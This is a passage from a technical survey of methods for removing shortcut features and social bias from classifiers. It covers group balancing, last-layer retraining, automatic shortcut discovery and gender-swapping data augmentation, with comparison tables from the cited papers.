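Cutting the groups to equal size was also about seven times faster per epoch than group DRO, and its accuracy stayed stable during long training. Drawing from each group equally often, by contrast, works only with careful early stopping, because the network still trains on all the majority examples and can memorise the few exceptions that keep reappearing. Cutting the classes, rather than the groups, to equal size lowered average worst-group accuracy to 69.6%, below that of ordinary training, presumably because it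 discards data without removing the shortcut.

### Going beyond equal groups

Asaad and colleagues go further and let the exceptions outnumber the bias-aligned examples. Their method, GERNE, draws two batches at each step. In the biased batch, each class has the same mix of shortcut values as in the training set. In the less biased batch, the mix moves a fraction c of the way towards equal shares. With L_b and L_lb for the losses on the two batches, the model follows the gradient of

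L_lb + β (L_lb − L_b),

which continues in the direction from the biased batch to the less biased one. On average, this is equivalent to training on a batch in which a shortcut value that has share α within its class has the share

α + c(β + 1)(1/A − α),

where A is the number of shortcut values. In Waterbirds, 5% of waterbirds are over land. With c = 0.5 and β = 1, their effective share becomes 50%, as in group balancing. With β = 1.2 it becomes about 55%. With β = −1 the method reduces to ordinary training with balanced classes.

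When group labels are available, GERNE's extra step past balancing the groups makes little difference on coloured digits. With 0.5% exceptions, GERNE reached 77.8%, compared with 77.7% for equal groups. The difference was larger on the bias-conflicting faces of BFFHQ, where GERNE reached 77.1% and equal groups reached 69.8%.

When the training data has no group labels, Asaad and colleagues first train a biased model. Within each class, they then put the examples for which this model gives the correct label the lowest probability into a separate pseudo-group. With these pseudo-groups, GERNE scored 77.3% on the same digits, almost as much as with real labels, and 90.2% in the worst group on Waterbirds. When they limited the pseudo-group to about 28 images, all of them were true exceptions, of the 249 in the training set. Accuracy was still about 70%, twice that of ordinary training, which suggests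 that a small pseudo-group without mistakes can be enough.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Its last layer turns internal features into logits, and the problem may be mainly how much weight this layer gives each feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in 2022 with deep feature reweighting (DFR). They froze every layer except the last, which they retrained on held-out data with groups of equal size. DFR needs group labels only for the held-out data.

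Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, remove that requirement by using the first model's errors. Their method, AFR, trains a network in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data. It then retrains the last layer on the other 20% with weights proportional to

β_y × e^(−γp),

where p is the probability that the first model gives to the correct label, γ controls how strongly errors count, and β_y is one divided by the size of the class. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.05 gets 52 times the weight of one from the same class with p = 0.95. On Waterbirds, this setting gave the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight each. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

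The network has never seen the held-out 20%, so it can't have memorised the exceptions there. AFR therefore doesn't need a deliberately biased first model or early stopping in the first stage. The same network serves as both the biased model and the starting point for the debiased one.

The table compares worst-group accuracies. The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia in images from two sources, with the source as the shortcut.

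| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 52.3% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 56.0% |
| DFR, with group labels | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 59.8% |

Ordinary training reached only 4.4% accuracy on the worst X-ray group, but its average accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 70.1% for AFR. AFR took about 6% longer than ordinary training. JTT took about three times as long as ordinary training, partly because the repeated examples lengthen each epoch of the final model.

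CelebA shows a limit of all error-based methods. The group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times as large as the worst group, so error-based weighting puts most of the weight on the larger group. Retraining the last layer with weights based on true group sizes would have reached 86%. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the best possible weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. Better weighting formulas are therefore unlikely to close this gap without additional information.

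### Mislabelled examples

All methods that give more weight to the biased model's errors have trouble with wrong labels. If someone has labelled a landbird against a land background as a waterbird, the biased model will predict "landbird" and appear to be wrong. The image then looks bias-conflicting, and JTT may repeat it 100 times.

Mislabelled examples can easily outnumber real exceptions. Suppose 1% of coloured digits have an unusual colour and 10% of labels are replaced at random. One in ten of the random labels is correct by chance, so 9% of the digits are mislabelled, nine times as many as the exceptions.

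Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, added wrong labels to the training data and ran Learning from Failure and JTT with their published settings. As the share of wrong labels grew, both methods performed worse than ordinary training. The weights for mislabelled bias-aligned examples overlapped with those for correctly labelled exceptions, so no threshold could separate them.

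Even a little label noise can make Learning from Failure break down. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), 1% of the labels in a version of the coloured digits were random. Training with Learning from Failure collapsed after a few iterations and didn't recover, while the other debiasing methods in the comparison tolerated the noise. The relative-difficulty weight may worsen the problem, because the weight of a mislabelled example approaches 1 as the debiased model memorises the wrong label.

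Cleaning the data first can remove real exceptions, because methods for finding wrong labels also pick out examples that are hard to learn. Ahn and Yun found that several such methods removed nearly all of about 5,000 mislabelled images, along with many of the real exceptions. When they gave the exceptions 50 times the usual weight beforehand, the methods could remove wrong labels without losing the exceptions. This required knowing which examples were exceptions, but it suggests that debiasing should come before cleaning.

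Ahn and Yun's method, DENEB, finds the exceptions without using their labels. It first trains a biased model, using only examples with low loss after a warm-up period. It then measures the entropy of the biased model's prediction for each example and samples examples for the final model in proportion to that entropy. A prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.11, and one of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has an entropy of 1.09, so the uncertain example appears about ten times as often. A mislabelled landbird over land gets no extra weight, because the biased model's prediction is confident whatever the label. The final model trains with a method that tolerates wrong labels. Ahn and Yun got the best results with generalised cross-entropy, the loss that Nam et al. use for the biased model.

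With 1% of examples as exceptions and 10% label noise, accuracy on coloured digits rose from 39.2% with ordinary training to 91.8%. Accuracy on BAR, the dataset of actions in unusual places, rose from 54.4% to 62.3%.

DENEB needs a different kind of biased model from the other methods. A model that used only the background would be as confident about a waterbird over land as about a landbird over land, so its entropy would not reveal that the waterbird is the exception. The method works only if the biased model has learned enough about the real task to become uncertain when the bird and the background indicate different classes.

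## Finding the shortcut features and removing them from the representation

A list of misclassified examples, such as JTT's error set, doesn't show what the shortcut is, so someone has to look through the errors for a pattern, as Sanh et al. did with TinyBERT's errors. Several newer methods are designed to identify the shortcut feature automatically. Engineers who know the feature can judge whether it is irrelevant to the task, find it in new data without annotations, or remove it from the model's internal representation.

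A biased model's predictions depend on its shortcut, so researchers can find the shortcut by studying those predictions. If deleting a word from many texts changes the predictions a lot, the model relies on that word. For images, researchers compare the internal features of pictures the model classifies correctly with those of pictures it misclassifies. Most of these methods examine an ordinarily trained model rather than a deliberately biased one, assuming that it has learned whatever shortcut is in the data.

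### Words that cause false alarms

A hate-speech classifier can learn to treat the word "Muslim" as evidence of hate, because hateful posts often mention Muslims. The usual remedy starts from a list of such words compiled by hand. In *Power of Explanations*, Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) instead use a four-step method that builds the list during training. They trained BERT on 22,036 posts from the social network Gab, 1,941 of them hateful.

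1. Train in the ordinary way for 1,000 iterations. Every 50 iterations, calculate each word's false positive proportion, which is the share of posts containing the word that the model wrongly classifies as hateful. A word becomes a candidate if this proportion is repeatedly above a threshold.
2. Measure each candidate's influence φ(w), the average drop in the model's hate score when the word is masked. The average covers versions of each post with other words masked at random. Words with an influence above a second threshold go on the list.
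3. Train for another 1,000 iterations with a penalty on the listed words.
4. Train for a final 1,000 iterations without the penalty.

With y for the true label and ŷ for the prediction, the loss in step 3 is

ordinary loss + λ Σ_w |ŷ − y| φ(w)²,

where the sum runs over the listed words. The penalty applies only to misclassified posts.

The first filter leaves about 0.2% of the words in the vocabulary, which saves time because masking every word would be too slow. It isn't enough alone, since a harmless word that nearly always appears alongside "Muslims" would have the same false positive proportion. The second filter excludes the harmless word because masking it would barely change the prediction.

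The list contained 12 of the 25 words on an existing manual list, including "muslim", "jews", "gay" and "black". It also had 20 others, such as "immigrant" and "liberal". Some words on the manual list, such as "race", had little influence on the model. Others, such as "transgender", influenced it, but mostly in posts that were hateful. The method misses both kinds of word because it looks only for shortcuts that cause errors.

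The table gives averages over ten runs. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.0% | 41.5% | 59.2% | 48.6 |
| Penalty on the manual list | 86.9% | 37.9% | 55.8% | 44.9 |
| Penalty on the automatic list | 89.1% | 45.1% | 52.5% | 48.0 |

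The gain in accuracy means little, because a model that never flagged anything would score 90.4%. The corrected model raises fewer false alarms but also misses more hate speech. The false positive proportion of the listed words fell to nearly zero, but the method uses that same measure to select the words. A separate test on harmless posts about these groups would be stronger evidence.

The penalty also more than halved the influence of words that the list missed, probably because BERT represents related words in similar ways. The penalty helps with "transgender", but the list also contains "nazi" and "racist", which can be real evidence of hate. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend keeping such lists short.

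### Shortcuts as rules a program can check

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a four-stage method that describes shortcuts with short pieces of code. Each piece returns true or false for any input, for example by checking whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. Code can describe a shortcut like word overlap, which a list of single words can't.

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes rules.
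2. A program runs every rule on 5,000 examples and tests whether it predicts a label. The association has to hold in two separate parts of the data.
3. For each remaining rule, a language model edits examples so that the rule no longer holds but the correct label stays the same. A second language model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the classifier depends on the feature.
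4. The rules divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and true or false. Debiasing methods can use these in place of group labels.

On MNLI, the language model generated 625 candidate rules, which the second stage reduced to ten. BERT depended on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, depended on six. The table shows five of the ten rules. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label when the rule holds with the odds when it doesn't. The last column shows how much the label's probability fell on average after the edit.

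| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Models that depend on it | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | both | 15.0 |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | both | 7.9 |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | both | 11.1 |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | BERT only | 6.8 |
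| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | neither | 7.4 |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last rule as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. But the fall of 7.4 points is almost as large as the one for negation. The rule holds for only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to detect the effect.

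For debiasing, the rules can replace the handcrafted features of He et al. In one product of experts, the biased model's only inputs were the rules' true or false values, and rare groups got extra weight. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. The HANS accuracy is still below the 68% to 71% that Clark et al. and Xiong et al. reached with features designed for word overlap. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose by only 4.1 points, from 74.5%.

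The results on toxic comments are better. Six of the ten rules for CivilComments include identity terms, and together they cover six of the eight identities in the test, all except "male" and "female". The researchers compared the rules with simpler ways of finding features, each time retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups.

| Source of the features | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
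|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Single words that predict the label | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Single words that pass stage 2 | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Language model's rules without testing | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

This matches the 70.1% that the same kind of retraining achieves with human group labels. Part of the 13-point gain probably comes from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, which every version does and which helped in Idrissi et al.'s experiments. The 3.7-point gain over the best alternative is a better estimate of what the rules add.

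The causal test doesn't establish that a feature is irrelevant to the task. The toxicity rule with the largest effect, 67 points, checks for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are often what makes a comment toxic. As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the method on film reviews and found that the model depended on none of the 13 sentiment-word rules they could test. They interpret this as the test correctly sparing legitimate features. Another explanation is that an edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the criticism in other words, so the model would probably still classify the review as negative.

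### Directions in an image network's features

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts in an image classifier without retraining it. They need the trained network and held-out images with class labels, but no shortcut annotations.

The method first cuts patches from the images that the network assigns to a given class and records the network's internal activations for each patch. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the activations A by a product UWᵀ, where U and W have no negative entries. Each column of W is a "concept", a direction in the network's representation, and U gives the amount of each concept in each patch. For Waterbirds, the method uses ten concepts per class, some of which respond to birds and others to sea or vegetation.

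To find out which concepts are shortcuts, they use the network's errors. For each misclassified image with activations a, they compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to the activations and take one step that would improve the prediction:

a′ = a − d × ∇L,

where d is the step size. If the network has missed a waterbird over land, the step tends to add the sea concept. If it has mistaken a landbird over water for a waterbird, the step tends to remove it. The bird concept changes less, since the missed waterbird already has bird features. A concept's score is the average of two rates, how often the step switches it on for missed members of the class and how often the step switches it off for false alarms. Concepts scoring above 0.55 count as shortcuts.

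At test time, they subtract these concepts from the activations and rescale the result to its original length. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Shortcut concepts removed | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Same number of random concepts removed | 43.7% | 45.4% |

These scores are far below the 80% to 90% reached by methods that retrain the network or its last layer, although the Waterbirds network was also smaller than usual. Unlike those methods, this one works on a finished model whose parameters can't be changed, but it needs enough errors to analyse.

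### Distances to class averages

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also keep the trained network fixed, but they use the positions of examples in its feature space. They argue that if the shortcut is strong enough, a waterbird over land will be closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird.

They show when this holds in a simple model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has the features

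(B × a, y, noise),

where the shortcut value a equals y with probability ρ and B is the shortcut's strength. The average for class +1 is ((2ρ − 1)B, 1, 0), and the average for class −1 is its negative. A bias-conflicting example of class +1 has features (−B, 1, noise). It lies closer to the wrong average exactly when

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1.

B has to exceed about 1.05 if the shortcut is right 95% of the time, and 1.41 if it is right 75% of the time. For weaker shortcuts, the method can't identify the exceptions.

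The method, NSF ("neutralizing spurious features"), takes the network's features for held-out examples and their class labels. It has four steps.

1. Split each class into examples closer to their own class average and examples closer to another's.
2. Average the two subsets' means, giving both equal weight. In the simple model this gives (0, 1, 0) for class +1, so the shortcut cancels out.
3. Fit one linear transformation, t(x) = w(x − b) + b, that moves all examples towards their class's balanced mean. It has a separate multiplier w and offset b for each feature. The best multiplier in the simple model is 0 for the shortcut and 1 for the real feature.
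4. Train a new last layer on the transformed features, drawing equally from bias-aligned examples and from exceptions that the transformation has moved back towards their own class.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 87.9% with the transformation alone, 86.9% with balanced sampling alone, and 91.4% with both. Fitting the transformation to random subsets gave only 74.0%, so the split contains information about the shortcut. After feature extraction, the procedure takes seconds.

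### Separating the proposal from the test

An example can lie close to the wrong class for reasons other than the shortcut, such as an unusual pose or a wrong label. A different network may show the shortcut more clearly. CHORD, the successor to NSF introduced in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), therefore takes candidate splits from several networks and tests each split in the network being debiased.

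For images, the proposals come from six pretrained networks, the original network, and sometimes a rescaled version of its features that makes small differences within a class stand out. All the proposals use NSF's distance rule. A split is only a list of which examples go in each subset, so CHORD can transfer it between networks without matching their features.

For each split, CHORD fits a transformation that reduces the difference between the two subsets in the original network's features. It keeps an example only if the example was closer to the wrong class before the transformation and is closest to its own class afterwards. Examples supported by more networks generally get more weight when CHORD retrains the last layer. CHORD does not use the additional networks to make the final predictions.

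The table shows worst-group accuracy. The X-ray task is from CheXpert, a collection of over 200,000 chest radiographs.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% | 31.2% |
| NSF | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% | 70.2% |
| CHORD | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 71.4% |
| DFR, with group labels | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | – |
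| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 74.5% |

CHORD matches or beats methods that use group labels on the first two datasets. Its 10-point lead on CivilComments is surprising, and differences in the experimental set-up may explain part of it. The comparison also favours CHORD because the pretrained networks add knowledge from other data. Average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.8% on CelebA and from 89.8% to 81.6% on CheXpert.

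Control experiments on CelebA support both proposing splits with pretrained networks and testing them. Replacing all six networks' splits with random ones of the same size reduced worst-group accuracy from 89.1% to 75.3%, so good proposals matter. With a single random split added, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% without the test and 83.4% with it, so the test prevents much of the harm from bad proposals.

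They also trained a model to recognise emotions in speech and evaluated it with five definitions of the groups, based on the speakers' sex, race and age. Worst-group accuracy improved under all five, from 59.6% to 67.0% on average. The method therefore doesn't seem to depend on one choice of shortcut.

### Penalising dependence on the biased model

Other methods remove the shortcut during training. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) introduce ReBias, which trains a debiased model whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible from those of a biased model. The biased model's design suits the shortcut. For texture, it can be an image network that processes only small regions at a time, and for videos, it can be a network that does not use motion.

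ReBias measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains as a kind of covariance that also captures non-linear relationships. HSIC compares how similar the debiased model's outputs are for each pair of examples with how similar the biased model's outputs are for the same pair. It is high when pairs with similar outputs from one model also have similar outputs from the other. With the usual choice of similarity measure, it is zero only if the two models' outputs are independent.

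With f for the debiased model, g for the biased model and L for the classification loss, the objective is

min_f { L(f) + λ max_g [HSIC(f, g) − λ_g L(g)] }.

ReBias trains both models to classify well. It also trains the debiased model to differ from the biased one, and the biased model to stay similar to the debiased one, which pushes the biased model toward any shortcut that the debiased model still uses. Training alternates between the two models, as *RC2020 Report* (2021), a reproduction study, confirms from the published code. Unlike gradient reversal, ReBias needs no shortcut annotations, but it requires choosing a suitable biased model.

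Bahng and colleagues illustrate the effect with artificial data with one shortcut coordinate and one real coordinate, which always agree in training. On test data without the correlation, an ordinary network got 55% right, and a ReBias network whose biased model saw only the shortcut coordinate got 89%. Weighting methods can't help here because there are no bias-conflicting examples to emphasise. ReBias still works because the choice of biased model determines which coordinate it avoids.

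Full independence would be the wrong goal on most real data, because if both models predict the training labels well, their outputs have to be related. The strength λ therefore sets a compromise between accuracy and independence.

### Exchanging shortcut features between examples

Repeating the same few exceptions has limited value. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested this by varying how many different exceptions were available and how often they appeared in training. The table shows accuracy on test images where shortcut and label are unrelated.

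| Exceptions in the dataset | Exceptions in each batch | Coloured digits | Damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |

Training worked better with varied exceptions shown rarely than with the same few shown constantly. Lee et al. therefore create new exceptions inside the network. One encoder learns the shortcut using generalised cross-entropy, and a second learns the real features using Nam et al.'s relative-difficulty weights. Each image then has two lists of internal features, for example one for its colour and one for its shape.

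After some normal training, the method shuffles the colour features among the images in each batch. The shape of a red 3 may be paired with the colour of a green 7, and the main classifier still has to predict "3". Since most images are bias-aligned, the new combinations include many shapes that never appeared among the real exceptions. Shuffling too early doesn't help, because the two encoders haven't yet separated colour from shape.

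The method has trouble when there are several shortcuts. Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023), in *Partition-and-Debias*, tested it on digits with seven shortcuts, including colour, position and background texture. It reached 44.5%, while ordinary training reached 53.9%. They found that texture was easiest to recover from the early layers of a network, and position and size from the late ones, so a single exchange at the end may miss some shortcuts.

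Their own method, which separates and swaps features at four depths and combines the four predictions, reached 70.4%. Most of the gain came from using several depths, since a version that combined predictions from all four without the other debiasing steps reached 67.5%.

### Checking a feature by hand

A name or picture of a feature is most useful when the feature might be legitimate. A reader of UNMASK's toxicity rules can see that "mentions a race" is a shortcut and "contains an insult" probably isn't, and can delete the insult rule before debiasing.

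Vitry et al. provide the patches that activate each concept most strongly, with automatically generated labels. For landbirds the labels included "bamboo", and for waterbirds "wave" and "sea". On CelebA, one supposed shortcut for "blond" consisted of patches of long blond hair. Removing that concept may remove evidence that the classifier needs, which a worst-group score wouldn't reveal. Another concept showed that dark backgrounds made the network favour "not blond", a shortcut the usual gender annotations don't cover.

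NSF, CHORD, ReBias and feature exchange don't identify the features they remove. Heat maps of the parts of an image a network uses can help, and for NSF they suggest that the original X-ray classifier relied on medical devices. The maps are harder to interpret on CelebA, where the original network relied on the hair and the debiased one on the face. This would be the opposite of what debiasing a hair-colour classifier should do, so the maps probably come from a second experiment in which the task was to predict gender.

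### When the shortcut and the target share a direction

Removing a shortcut feature is safe only if the network represents it separately from the features the task needs. Suppose the shortcut and target directions have a cosine similarity of c, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Removing the shortcut direction leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the target direction's length, which is 60% at c = 0.8 and zero at c = 1.

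This may be what happened when Vitry and colleagues applied their method to coloured digits. Removing the colour concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the held-out data. Removing random concepts lowered it further, so the method had found directions related to colour. The researchers suggest that these directions also carried information about the digits' shapes.

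In language tasks too, erasing a shortcut feature can remove information the classifier needs, as He et al. warned. A natural language inference model needs to know which words the two sentences share, even if it doesn't use word overlap as a shortcut. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions for their verified rules from BERT's representation, accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 65.4% after erasing the directions, compared with 71.8% after retraining the last layer on balanced groups. Balancing the groups makes the shortcut less useful for predicting the label but leaves the information in the representation, where the classifier can still combine it with other evidence.

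## Comparison with swapping terms in the training data

Term swapping leaves the model and its loss alone and edits the training texts instead. For gender, the procedure has four steps.

1. List pairs of words, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress".
2. Copy every training text, replacing each listed word with its partner.
3. Give the copy the same label as the original.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together, in the ordinary way.

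Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, and Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, developed the method independently. Lu and colleagues named it counterfactual data augmentation. If D is the training set and c(x) is the swapped version of text x, the new training set is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) in D}.

The table shows the effect on 1,000 imaginary tweets, half of which contain "she" and half "he".

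| | Abusive, before | Harmless, before | Abusive, after | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" | 300 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| "He" | 100 | 400 | 400 | 600 |

Before swapping, 60% of the tweets with "she" are abusive, compared with 20% of those with "he". Afterwards, both figures are 40%. The two rows always end up equal because each new count is the sum of the two old counts for that label.

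Cutting the four groups to equal size would also make gender and label independent, but it would leave only 400 tweets. Unlike balancing, swapping also ensures that every sentence appears once with each word and has the same label both times, so the word doesn't help to predict the label even in combination with the rest of the sentence.

### Coreference resolution

Coreference resolution is the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The mechanic called the receptionist because she needed an address", "she" probably refers to the mechanic, but a system that relies on gender stereotypes will choose the receptionist.

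Zhao and colleagues built a test set called WinoBias from 3,160 sentences of this kind about 40 occupations. They tested systems trained on OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts in which over 80% of the people and characters referred to by gendered pronouns are male. To make the word list, they asked crowd workers to rewrite phrases for the opposite gender. They also replaced names with codes such as "E1", because names can reveal gender.

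The table gives F1 scores for a neural system on the harder WinoBias sentences, where the answer can only be worked out from knowledge of the situation. The system represents words as lists of numbers called word vectors, and a separate method has reduced gender stereotypes in the debiased vectors. All rows except the first use anonymised names.

| | OntoNotes | Answer fits stereotype | Answer contradicts stereotype | Gap |
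|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.7 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Debiased word vectors | 66.5 | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 |
| Swapping | 66.2 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 |
| Both | 66.3 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 |

Anonymising names alone only reduced the gap to 21.3 points. The average of the two WinoBias scores hardly changed in any row. The system lost correct answers where the stereotype had helped and gained about as many where it had caused errors, so it seems to have stopped using gender without getting better at understanding the situations.

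Lu and colleagues measured bias as the difference in a system's internal score when "he" becomes "she". Swapping reduced this difference by 66% in one coreference system and 68% in another, with almost no change in accuracy. When they combined swapping with debiasing the second system's word vectors both before and after training, the bias was about as large as at the start but favoured women instead of men.

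### Abusive tweets

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, trained classifiers on 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist. One such classifier labeled "You are a good woman" as sexist. To measure this gender bias, they generated 576 pairs of sentences, some offensive and some harmless, with the sentences in each pair differing only in a gendered word.

They compared error rates for the two genders. With T for the set of genders, FPR for the overall false positive rate and FPR_t for the rate on sentences about gender t, the false positive gap is

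Σ_{t in T} |FPR − FPR_t|.

The false negative gap is the same sum calculated for missed abuse. The test has the same number of sentences for each gender, so each sum equals the difference between the two genders' error rates.

The table shows results for a recurrent network. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random abusive text a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

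| | AUC, original tweets | AUC, generated sentences | False negative gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| Debiased word vectors | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.274 | 0.270 |
| Swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Both | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| Both, after training on a larger dataset | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.081 | 0.059 |

In the best of three network types, swapping terms and using debiased word vectors together cut the gaps by 98% and 89%, and lowered performance on the original tweets by about 1.5%. Swapping alone cut both gaps by about 85% in that network, but by only 46% and 60% in a convolutional network.

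With both corrections, the classifier had smaller gaps between genders but still made many errors for both, with an AUC of only 0.667 on the generated sentences. Training first on 60,000 tweets from a less biased dataset improved its performance much more, though it left somewhat larger gaps.

### Gender in natural language inference

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Sharma, Dey and Sinha, 2021) pairs premises such as "A nurse is sitting on a bench in the park" with two hypotheses, "This text talks about a female occupation" and the same sentence with "male" instead of "female". It covers 38 occupations and excludes premises that contain names or gendered words. A model that doesn't rely on stereotypes should give both hypotheses the same probability of entailment.

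The table shows the average difference between the two probabilities, in percentage points, before and after swapping gendered words in the training data. BART is another pretrained language model.

| | SNLI, before | SNLI, after | MNLI, before | MNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.0 | 35.0 | 24.1 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa | 27.2 | 34.0 | 21.9 | 21.0 |
| BART | 34.9 | 31.7 | 16.3 | 21.3 |

Swapping reduced the difference for BERT on both datasets but increased it for RoBERTa on SNLI and for BART on MNLI. It also increased those two differences when the premises came from other datasets. Accuracy on the original tasks changed by less than one point in every case. Sharma and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining bias comes from the pretraining text, which the swaps didn't change.

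Small test sets can misrepresent such effects. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, studied a classifier of film reviews. They selected test sentences on which swapping a gendered word barely changed the prediction. Only two of these contained "actor" or "actress", and on those two the classifier seemed slightly biased against "actress". They then generated 141,780 similar sentences by changing up to three other words, and the average bias was in the opposite direction. Training with swapped copies reduced the bias on the generated sentences and lowered accuracy only from 82.9% to 82.5%.

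### Swaps that produce bad sentences

Blind swapping turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth", an example that Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) repeat in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*. It would also turn Queen Elizabeth into King Elizabeth. Lu and colleagues therefore don't swap a gendered word that refers to someone with a proper name. They also use parts of speech to decide whether "her" becomes "him" or "his". These rules don't prevent "he gave birth", which is grammatical.

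Occasional nonsense may not do much harm. Lu and colleagues found that blind swapping reduced gender bias in a next-word prediction model by 85%, compared with 46% for the more careful version, and was no worse for prediction quality. But their measure of bias uses the same blind swaps, which gives blind swapping an advantage.

The problem is worse in languages where other words have to agree with a noun's gender. In Spanish, "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) becomes "la ingeniera experta", so changing the noun alone produces an ungrammatical phrase. To handle this, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, parse the sentence, change the gender of one noun, infer which other words need to change, and generate the new word forms.

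The third step uses a probability model over grammatical tags such as "feminine, singular". With m_i for the tag of word i, the probability of a full set of tags is proportional to

Π φ_i(m_i) × ψ(m_i, m_j),

where the product runs over pairs of words that the parse connects. The factor ψ is large when the two tags agree in the way the grammar requires. The factor φ_i is larger when word i keeps its original tag, so the model changes no more than it needs to.

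In sentences that native speakers had converted by hand, the model found 74% of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. A simple set of agreement rules found 51% and 40%. The model often fails when two nouns refer to the same person. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may change the engineer's gender but not the writer's. Still, training on the converted sentences reduced gender stereotyping in language models by a factor of 2.5 on average across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, without making their output less grammatical.

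### Words that are not on the list

Swapping removes only the correlations between the listed words and the label. If sexist tweets often mention make-up, the word "make-up" predicts the label just as well after "he" and "she" are swapped.

Identity terms have the same problem. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in the first sentence leaves "church" unchanged, so a classifier can still distinguish the original sentence from the altered one.

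Longer lists help to some extent. For *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) compiled about 15,000 terms for religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender identity and sexual orientation, with information to distinguish uses such as "black" as a colour and as a race. They compared ways to correct a toxicity dataset, and adding copies with the identity terms swapped gave the highest AUC and the smallest differences between identity groups on artificial test sentences. Their list leaves out associated words such as "temple" and phrases such as "same-sex marriage".

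With a long list of terms, one must also choose which swaps to make. Swapping two genders doubles the training set and lengthens training, while a list of 50 identity terms could produce 49 altered copies of a single comment. In one of their methods, Garg and colleagues limit this growth by drawing a single random replacement each time.

### Labels that should change

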